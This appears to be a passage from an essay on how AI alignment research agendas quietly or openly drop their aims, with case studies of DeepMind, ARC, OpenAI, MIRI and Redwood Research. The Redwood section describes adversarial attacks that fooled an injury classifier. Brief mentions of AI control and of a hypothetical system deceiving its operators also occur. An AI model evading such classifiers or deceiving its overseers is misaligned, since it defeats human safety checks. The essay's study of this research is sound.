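Goldacre's team checked whether the researchers had declared each change, and deliberately did not judge whether their reasons were good. A complete assessment needs both judgements, because a declared change can still be a bad one. metaresearch.nl's *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an imaginary researcher, Reggie, who reports every departure from his plan. The article argues that if everyone could do this freely, preregistration would no longer limit opportunistic analysis. Reggie says he made some of his changes before he analysed the data, but readers have to take his word for it. The article proposes registering the study in stages, with a dated record of each. The equivalent for a research agenda would be a short note written when the aim changes, which is better evidence than an account reconstructed a year or two later.

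A change is justified here if something the researchers learned, either from their own results or from outside the study, made it reasonable. One trial of eczema treatments, for example, raised its target from 200 patients to 303 after new evidence from outside the trial suggested that a smaller improvement in symptoms could matter to patients than the researchers had assumed.

The two questions allow four combinations, which the hypothetical Lantern project can illustrate. Suppose its researchers discover that some lies leave no trace in a model's internal calculations. They publish the evidence and write that they now aim to catch nine lies in ten. This is legitimate evolution, because what they learned justifies the change of agenda and they declare it, so readers can see what happened to the old aim.

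Now suppose the Lantern researchers make the same discovery but simply start describing Lantern as a project for catching most lies. The new aim is just as sensible, but another team may spend two years on a complete translator because nobody warned it about the obstacle, and funders may keep expecting trustworthy answers from every model. If the researchers also present the smaller aim as the one they always had, they have combined an unacknowledged retreat, which means giving up a stated aim without conceding it, with a story of continuity.

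A change can also be declared without being justified. The researchers might announce that they are dropping the translator because a new donor prefers work on whether chatbots are polite. They have found no evidence against the translator, although they may have had no choice if their other funding had run out. Outsiders can at least see that the idea remains untested, and somebody else can take it up.

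If the researchers change direction to please the donor and never mention it, outsiders are likely to assume, wrongly, either that the translator failed or that work on it continues. This is the worst combination. Of the two mixed cases, a sound decision that nobody announced will often do more damage than a poor one made openly, because people can argue with a poor decision only if they know about it.

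### The observer's questions

An outsider who wants to place a real agenda in one of these combinations can ask six questions, in this order:

1. What was the aim, in the researchers' own words, and on what date did they state it?
2. Which part of the agenda changed: the label, the people, the problem, the method, the aim or the payoff claim?
3. Would success in the present work deliver the old aim?
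4. Does any document by the researchers say what became of the old aim?
5. Does the new version risk a new prediction, one that could turn out to be false?
6. Do descriptions written for funders, recruits or the public still cite the old payoff?

An observer has to establish the original aim first, because one who starts from the present version will tend to read it back into the past. The observer can then ask whether success in the new work would achieve the old aim. If it would, as with MIRI's retitled agenda, the researchers have nothing to concede and the observer can stop looking for a concession.

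If it would not, the search for a concession settles whether they declared the change.

The question about predictions, which comes from Lakatos, helps an observer judge whether the change was justified, but it isn't enough alone. The observer should also look for results published before the change that gave the researchers a reason for it. The last question matters even when a team has conceded, because it can admit in a technical post that it has dropped an aim and keep raising money with the old promise.

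### Four cases in one table

| Question | DeepMind's interpretability pivot | ARC's heuristic arguments | OpenAI's Superalignment | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated aim | Complete reverse-engineering, as the team recalled it later | December 2021: get a model to report what it knows | July 2023: solve the core problem in four years | March 1989: a claim of heat from tabletop fusion |
| Part that changed | Aim narrowed, methods widened | Method, then the nearest target | Team, compute and the wording of the compute promise | Label |
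| Would success now deliver the old aim? | No | Only with several further steps | Not by itself | Yes, if the result concerns useful heat |
| Document on the old aim's fate | Yes, December 2025 | Partly: postponed, with a reason | None known | None needed, since proponents still pursue it |
| New prediction at risk | Yes, project by project | Yes, with a rough date for failure | A 2028 target, but for AI research in general | The new name adds none |
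| Old payoff still cited? | Mostly not | Through an older post | The 2023 page remains, without a note | Yes, consistently with the aim |
| Was the change declared? | Yes | Mostly | The closure yes, the fate of the goal no | Yes, as a change of name |
| Was it justified by what was learned? | Probably, but disputed | Probably in 2022, too early to say since | Cannot be judged | Partly, since nobody had established fusion |

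The DeepMind column shows the most openness. One commenter, who had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Neel Nanda for writing the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision he "once dreamed of" for the field is probably dead.

The evidence is weak on when reverse-engineering was the team's aim. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Those might have been steps toward reverse-engineering, and the phrase "dreamed of" suggests a hope more than a promise. Outside descriptions of the payoff have changed too. Arb Research now describes pragmatic interpretability as a way to develop monitoring and control tools quickly.

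Critics on both sides dispute DeepMind's justification for the change. Leo Gao thinks ambitious interpretability is still worth the effort, which would mean DeepMind gave up too early. The critic who thanked Nanda called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", which would mean the team could have changed course years earlier. The team's negative results on autoencoders make the change reasonable but don't prove either critic wrong.

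ARC's column has the most conditional answers. Its 2022 change easily passes the test. Christiano has publicly explained the later move to random networks as a postponement, but nobody can yet say whether ARC will abandon the postponed work.

It remains unclear whether anything the Superalignment team learned justified closing the team, or whether OpenAI has given up its goal. The evidence shows only that OpenAI has not declared a change of goal so far. The narrowing of the compute promise is a clearer case because the original and narrower wordings are both on record.

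Cold fusion does surprisingly well on this test for a subject with such a poor reputation, because the questions detect changes of aim and its proponents have mostly kept theirs. The questions cannot show whether a claim is true, and a programme that has been open about everything may still be entirely wrong.

### Likely false alarms

An observer who uses these questions will sometimes accuse people of retreats that never happened, probably most often because the aim belonged to somebody else. Sam Marks, for example, never relied on sparse autoencoders to give an exhaustive account of a model, so it would be a mistake to accuse him of lowering his aim. It would also be a mistake to treat a theory of change that a catalogue's reviewers supplied as the researchers' own promise.

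Different words can also describe the same thing. Claesen and colleagues found one study that planned to measure "racial prejudice" and reported on "racial bias". Goldacre's team admitted two coding errors, and made both by overlooking an outcome that the trial report described in unfamiliar terms. Alignment researchers often rename their concepts, so the absence of a phrase is weak evidence that they have dropped the aim it described.

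Some concessions are hard to find. DeepMind's most exact account of its old aim is in a footnote, and other researchers concede in a talk, a podcast or a reply to a comment. An observer who has searched only a team's website should say so instead of writing that no concession exists. It may also be too soon for a concession, if the deadline is still ahead or the researchers have postponed the aim until they solve an earlier problem. But a postponement with no condition for resuming can last indefinitely, so the observer should check whether the researchers have said what they are waiting for.

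Other changes are real but too small to matter, like the eighty-first child. Careful people can disagree about where to draw the line. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the researchers concerned and received replies about 19 of the 23 papers. The replies led them to correct 14 of their 162 judgements, and in eight cases the two sides never agreed. Anyone who assesses an AI agenda can also send the researchers a draft and publish their answer next to the verdict.

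## What continuity hides and whether a concession is owed

An observer can use the six questions to show that researchers dropped an aim without saying so, but not to show that they did anything wrong. No rule requires alignment researchers to announce that they have abandoned a plan, and writing the announcement takes time they could spend on the next one. The argument for announcing it anyway depends on how other people use the record they leave.

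### The argument for conceding

The argument has four premises:

1. People choose careers, grants and safety plans partly by looking at what others have tried and how it turned out.
2. When researchers who have missed an aim tell a story of continuity, the failure drops out of that record.
3. A concession puts the failure back, at a cost the researchers can usually bear.
4. People who publish a claim that others rely on should correct it when it stops being true, if they can do so at a bearable cost.

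It follows that researchers who have given up a stated aim usually owe a concession to the people who rely on it.

The premise about correcting claims is a moral one. Without it, the argument would establish only that concessions are useful, not that they are owed. But the duty it describes is an ordinary one. If a hiking club publishes a map showing a footbridge and the bridge washes away, the club should say so, because somebody may be planning a route across it. One line on the club's website would be enough, without an apology or an explanation of why the bridge fell.

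The same principle limits the duty to concede failure. Researchers who once mentioned a hope over dinner owe the public nothing, but a team that published an aim, hired people to pursue it and raised money for it owes much more.

The premise about how people choose is plausible, though it isn't true of everyone. On the Effective Altruism Forum page for a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), a commenter asked for a list of the institute's recent outputs and spending. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was appealing only to donors who would fund a range of unusual bets without a full justification of each, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money. Some people do give this way, but even a donor who expects most bets to fail needs some idea of how often one pays off. The commenter then asked which projects had succeeded, which had been justifiable failures,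 and what they showed about the team's competence, and pointed out that other organisations with equally flexible plans have to answer such questions. The employee then named, as a personal opinion, two successes and one failure.

### Twenty invented agendas

Suppose a field has 20 agendas, and 12 of them miss their aims. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The researchers behind three of the 12 say so. The other nine teams give their work a new name and carry on, and nobody mentions the old aim. An outsider who counts the announced failures finds

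3 / 20 = 15%

but the true rate is

12 / 20 = 60%

The difference matters to anyone who has to plan around the field. A government might back three agendas in the hope that at least one will work. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail appears to be 0.15³, or about 0.3%, but it is really 0.6³, or about 22%.

The researchers who conceded also lose out. If a second field had the same 20 agendas and the same 12 misses, but everyone in it conceded, a funder would see a failure rate of 60% there and 15% in the first field. The funder would then move money to the first field, where failures are hidden, which gives researchers a good reason not to be the first to concede.

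A sceptical funder who knows that researchers rename their projects will treat the reported 15% as a minimum. That helps a little, but the funder still can't tell whether the true figure is 20% or 60%, and will start to doubt teams whose work really did continue. A high rate of missed aims is also no disgrace, since eight successes out of 20 might be excellent if the aims were ambitious.

Nobody knows how often alignment research agendas quietly change their aims. To estimate this, somebody would have to sample agendas and follow each from its first stated aim, as medical researchers did when they looked for outcome switching. A commenter who thanked Neel Nanda for DeepMind's open change of aim wrote "Most people pivot quietly", but one remark can't replace such a study. The commenter was apparently Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, since he described leaving interpretability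 out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper on which Hendrycks was the lead author. The commenter also linked to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in which Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had already argued that years of work on interpretability had given no insight into how AI behaves.

Hendrycks has watched the field for a long time, so his impression is some evidence. But he gave no count, and he was using the occasion to say that he had been right about interpretability. Examples of researchers who changed direction openly don't refute him either. Daniel Tan, for instance, has publicly explained why he prefers simpler, "prosaic" methods to mechanistic interpretability, which he compares to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene. Open changes like this are easier to find than quiet pivots because the researchers wrote about them.

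### What newcomers never learn to want

Richard Ngo, replying to DeepMind's announcement, described a loss that wouldn't appear in any failure rate. He recalled that MIRI, Paul Christiano and a few others had been trying to make fundamental scientific progress in understanding intelligence, and at least knew what making it would feel like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and various others no longer think such progress is plausible. Ngo disagrees with them, but his complaint was about the people who come next, who he feared would give up on the aim "before they even know what they've given up on".

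A student who joins the field in 2026 might learn interpretability as a set of tools for catching particular faults in a model, and never encounter the aim of understanding the whole network. If that aim later becomes feasible, perhaps because AI systems can do most of the labour, the student will be badly placed to notice. DeepMind's team named the aim it was dropping, so Ngo's fear applies more strongly to teams that drop an aim without saying so.

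The reply to Ngo mostly addressed another of his claims, that whole swathes of the field don't even aspire to solve misalignment. The reply defended the newer kinds of work and listed several that might prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The defender added that people using these methods might not be able to know in advance that they had solved the problem.

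This is a reasonable answer to the charge of not trying. It is also a plainer admission than anything in DeepMind's post that the field may have to do without the certainty that complete reverse-engineering was supposed to provide. But a newcomer would have to find it deep in a comment thread. It also doesn't address Ngo's worry about the next generation, since someone can do useful work on monitoring for years without hearing that people once hoped for more.

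### Why continuity is the easier story

Start-ups, which often change direction, or "pivot," face the same temptation. McDonald and Gao (2019), in *Pivoting Isn't Enough?*, examined how new companies explain a pivot to the customers, investors and journalists who believed the earlier plan. Founders managed this better if they had described their purpose broadly at the start and could present the new plan as another way of serving it. For example, a company can drop a stock-picking game and still seem consistent if it had promised to "help ordinary people invest" rather than promising the game itself.

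This is sound advice for a founder, and it needn't involve deceit. Applied to a research agenda, though, it leads to aims that nobody can fail to meet. A start-up's customers can try the new product and decide whether they like it, but people who rely on a research agenda usually can't test the result themselves, so they depend mostly on the precise aim to judge it.

*The Art of the Pivot* (Hampel, Tracey and Weber, 2020) describes a more encouraging case, the Impossible Project, which made film for old Polaroid cameras and had a devoted community of users. Many users turned hostile when the company began to combine film with digital technology, but it won a good number of them back by letting them see how it had struggled. One company can't establish a general rule, and photographers who love a product may be more forgiving than a grant committee. Still, the case suggests that founders may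 overestimate the harm of admitting trouble.

Organisations tend to outlive their aims, even when they achieve them. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a very large trial showed to be effective in 1955. The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected it to find another purpose, partly because its members valued the organisation itself and thought it could do other things well. In 1958 the foundation, now called the March of Dimes, turned to birth defects and arthritis.

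The polio foundation had achieved its aim, so it had no failure to concede. But its offices, staff, practised fundraisers and loyal volunteers gave it reason to continue, and an organisation that has failed may have them too. That an institute is still open and hiring is therefore very weak evidence of what happened to its original aim. People inside may sincerely feel that nothing essential has changed, because their colleagues and sense of purpose are the same.

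### MIRI's admission of 2020

MIRI had the same reasons to play down changes in its views and plans, but twice described them fairly bluntly. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff told supporters that they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive soon. That year the institute also began a new line of research alongside its older mathematical work.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI was "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which would be transparent from the start, unlike ordinary neural networks. MIRI planned to write software to test its ideas, so it could now use good engineers as well as unusual mathematicians. Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon", and that some hoped it would eventually open ways to attack the entire list of basic alignment problems.

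In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a reason to publish them. He thought that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about that. He also listed drawbacks, including that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.

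In December 2019, while asking for $1 million, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight researchers in two years and expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares admitted that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusions. But he had "a sense of steady progress" and expected more exciting results before too long.

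On 21 December 2020, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, too difficult a subject or a flawed theory. Part of the problem was speed. He thought the field was working to a deadline and that people on a slow project would do better to switch to one with a real chance. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others began exploring alternatives.

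This is a clear concession. The people who had set the aim used the word "failed" and left the cause open where they didn't know it. They did so within about a year of Soares's last optimistic report, which had already disclosed the slow progress. Donors who gave in December 2019 backed a plan that its leaders abandoned a year later, but they had fair warning that it was behind.

Nine days later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used milder wording. It said the institute had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling back. The change need not have been deliberate, since newsletters compress things, but a subscriber who didn't open the full post could easily have thought the work was only delayed.

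Secrecy was a more serious limit. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for some research areas "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at", so other people can't check MIRI's conclusions or learn from its mistakes. Its writer thought MIRI's reflections on its general errors had only limited use. That seems right about the 2020 statement. It corrected the count of failures, but another team that wanted to build AI on new foundations would learn from it only that capable people had tried something similar for about three years and lost hope.

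In the 2025 exchange about donations, the MIRI employee said that a research push from "2020/2021" was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". The dates don't match the 2017 project, so this may have been a different one, but MIRI published too little about either for a reader to tell.

### MIRI's change of strategy in 2024

Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, published the next admission at the start of 2024. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. During 2023 it had therefore made policy and public communication its main focus, aiming for an international agreement to halt work towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon quoted Soares's "largely failed" in full and wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*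 (2024), the first since July 2022, gave subscribers the same news with little softening.

Bourgon also listed the institute's earlier strategies with their dates. The oldest was embarrassing, because the founders had started in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would make it more moral. Above the list he put one constant goal, that the long-term future should go well. McDonald and Gao describe the same technique, which works because it takes a very long time to show that anyone has missed a goal that broad. Here it did no harm, because he listed the narrower aims underneath and said what became of them.

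The announcement also included a dissenting footnote by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, who expected research to remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Readers could therefore see that some staff still thought technical work was worth funding.

As a result, MIRI announced that summer that its Agent Foundations team, which had carried on the older mathematical agenda, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would succeed in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided against both. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, still had no funding that August. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), he wrote that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the decision about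 the team, and later to grant and job applications.

The researchers suffered these losses because MIRI closed the team, and would have suffered them even if it had done so silently. MIRI's candour probably both helped and hurt them. Prospective funders could read that MIRI thought the team's work "stellar", but also that it doubted the work would matter in time.

One reader still asked for post-mortems on Agent Foundations and on the 2013 decision to concentrate on technical research. Another was surprised that an institute that wants to buy the world time would stop hosting research that could use that time. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders no longer had enough hope in this kind. The same reader wondered whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute needed a new name now that it wanted to ban much of that research worldwide.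 In this case, a new name would make the change of direction clearer.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, another nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a more useful account of a smaller failure. Its researchers wanted to see whether they could train an AI system never to do a particular bad thing, because future systems must never cause certain catastrophes even once. As a harmless test case, they had a language model continue short stories and trained a second model, the classifier, to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt. Redwood announced the project publicly while it was still under way, before it had results.

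The method was adversarial training, in which people try to fool the classifier and the developers train it on whatever fools it. Redwood Research reported that the classifier had become harder to fool with three kinds of attack: people working unaided, automatic paraphrasing, and people using a tool that helped them rewrite stories.

Some months later the researchers wrote in a follow-up that they "fell well short" of a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. The classifier still failed on randomly chosen stories, and the training hadn't made those failures less frequent. One researcher needed about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough to pass even the cautious threshold they had set.

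They also said that their first post had been too positive and that they regretted misleading readers about how much they had achieved. They added a correction at the top of that post, where anyone who follows an old link will see it.

The follow-up is most valuable for its diagnosis, which the researchers marked as informed speculation. They had told their contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on flagrant ones. They had also updated the model only once while collecting examples with their final tools. The task was a poor choice too, because a classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, and a bigger model would have scored better without anyone learning much about alignment. The catastrophes that worry Redwood, such as a system breaking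 into a data centre and feeding its operators false information, take skill, and a system that could manage them would understand what it was doing.

The researchers didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails. They said their own choices might explain the result and that they were still excited about the method. When a reader asked why they were stopping, they answered that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch and that they expected to learn faster from simpler tasks.

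Another team could repeat this project and avoid at least three mistakes, which no one could do with MIRI's. The admission seems to have done Redwood little harm. One commenter was glad to see people say "oops" and move on, and thought Redwood hadn't made a similar mistake since. But this was a single friendly reader on a forum that values such behaviour.

MIRI and Redwood both had substantial donors when they conceded. MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser in 2020 because it had already received about $6.4 million that year. A doctoral student with one grant, or a company with nervous investors, would be taking a larger risk, and it is less certain that a concession would do them little harm. Funders could reduce the risk by asking every recipient at the end of a grant what became of the stated aim, so that nobody would have to volunteer the information.

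### Objections

People who doubt that a concession is worth writing often say that everyone who matters already knows the agenda failed. This argument is somewhat persuasive in a small field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, provided about two-thirds of the money MIRI received in 2020, and its staff could have asked how the research was going. Most large funders of alignment work could do the same.

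But the 2018 announcement was largely a recruiting appeal. MIRI was asking engineers from a variety of backgrounds to change careers, and few of them would have been able to ask around. Government officials now make decisions about AI too, and they don't hear the gossip in Bay Area offices. Insiders also leave and forget, and the MIRI employee may have misremembered the date of the failed push. Ngo worries about the people who arrive after the insiders have gone.

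A second complaint, that labels don't matter, is correct about pure renaming, for which a note giving the old and new names is enough. The argument for concession concerns aims. But labels can also make a field look worse than it is, when an outsider counts ideas that survive under other names as dead. A field that keeps track of its labels would sometimes discover that it had done better than it thought.

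Skills can carry over, as others point out, and this is often the best reason for a successor programme. Redwood's researchers learned how to run such a project, and Google DeepMind's team told interpretability researchers to pick problems that suit their existing strengths. Nobody has to describe the earlier work as a waste. But a funder deciding whether to pay for a second attempt at the invented Lantern project needs to know that the first attempt stopped at nine lies in ten. Hearing that the first team is now doing excellent work on something else doesn't help the funder decide. Skills also don't always transfer. MIRI said in 2020 that some people were leaving because its new direction no longer suited them.

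The strongest objection to admitting failure publicly is that it can end work on an idea that would have succeeded later. This nearly happened to neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that the simplest kind, with one layer of adjustable connections, can't do some very easy things, such as detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Many people took this as evidence against neural networks in general, and interest declined, though the book was probably not the only reason. Networks with more layers don't have that limitation. In the 1980s researchers popularised a practical way to train them, and today's language models descend from that work.

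Minsky and Papert were critics, so this wasn't a case of researchers burying their own idea. But readers can over-interpret a concession in the same way. After 2020, some forum users took Soares's carefully worded "largely failed" to mean that MIRI had given up technical research altogether. People who worked there had to explain that Agent Foundations research had continued throughout, and that only Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped working daily on a technical agenda of their own.

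A concession can discourage work on an idea that might still succeed, which is a reason to concede precisely. Redwood said that it had missed its target but did not say that its method doesn't work. MIRI wrote that many of its staff still had some hope in the theory and that a few would try to rescue it. A statement like that gives an idea a better chance of revival than silence does, because others can find out where the last attempt stopped. Without one, a later team may repeat the same three years of work, or never start because of a rumour that MIRI tried it.

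The objection also affects when a concession is due. Researchers who had to declare failure at the first bad result would abandon good ideas, and Lakatos was right that it can be rational to persist for a long time despite a poor record. In December 2019 MIRI was disappointed but still working, and it gave its donors the honest progress report it owed them. A year later its leaders had moved their own efforts elsewhere, and another progress report would not have been honest.
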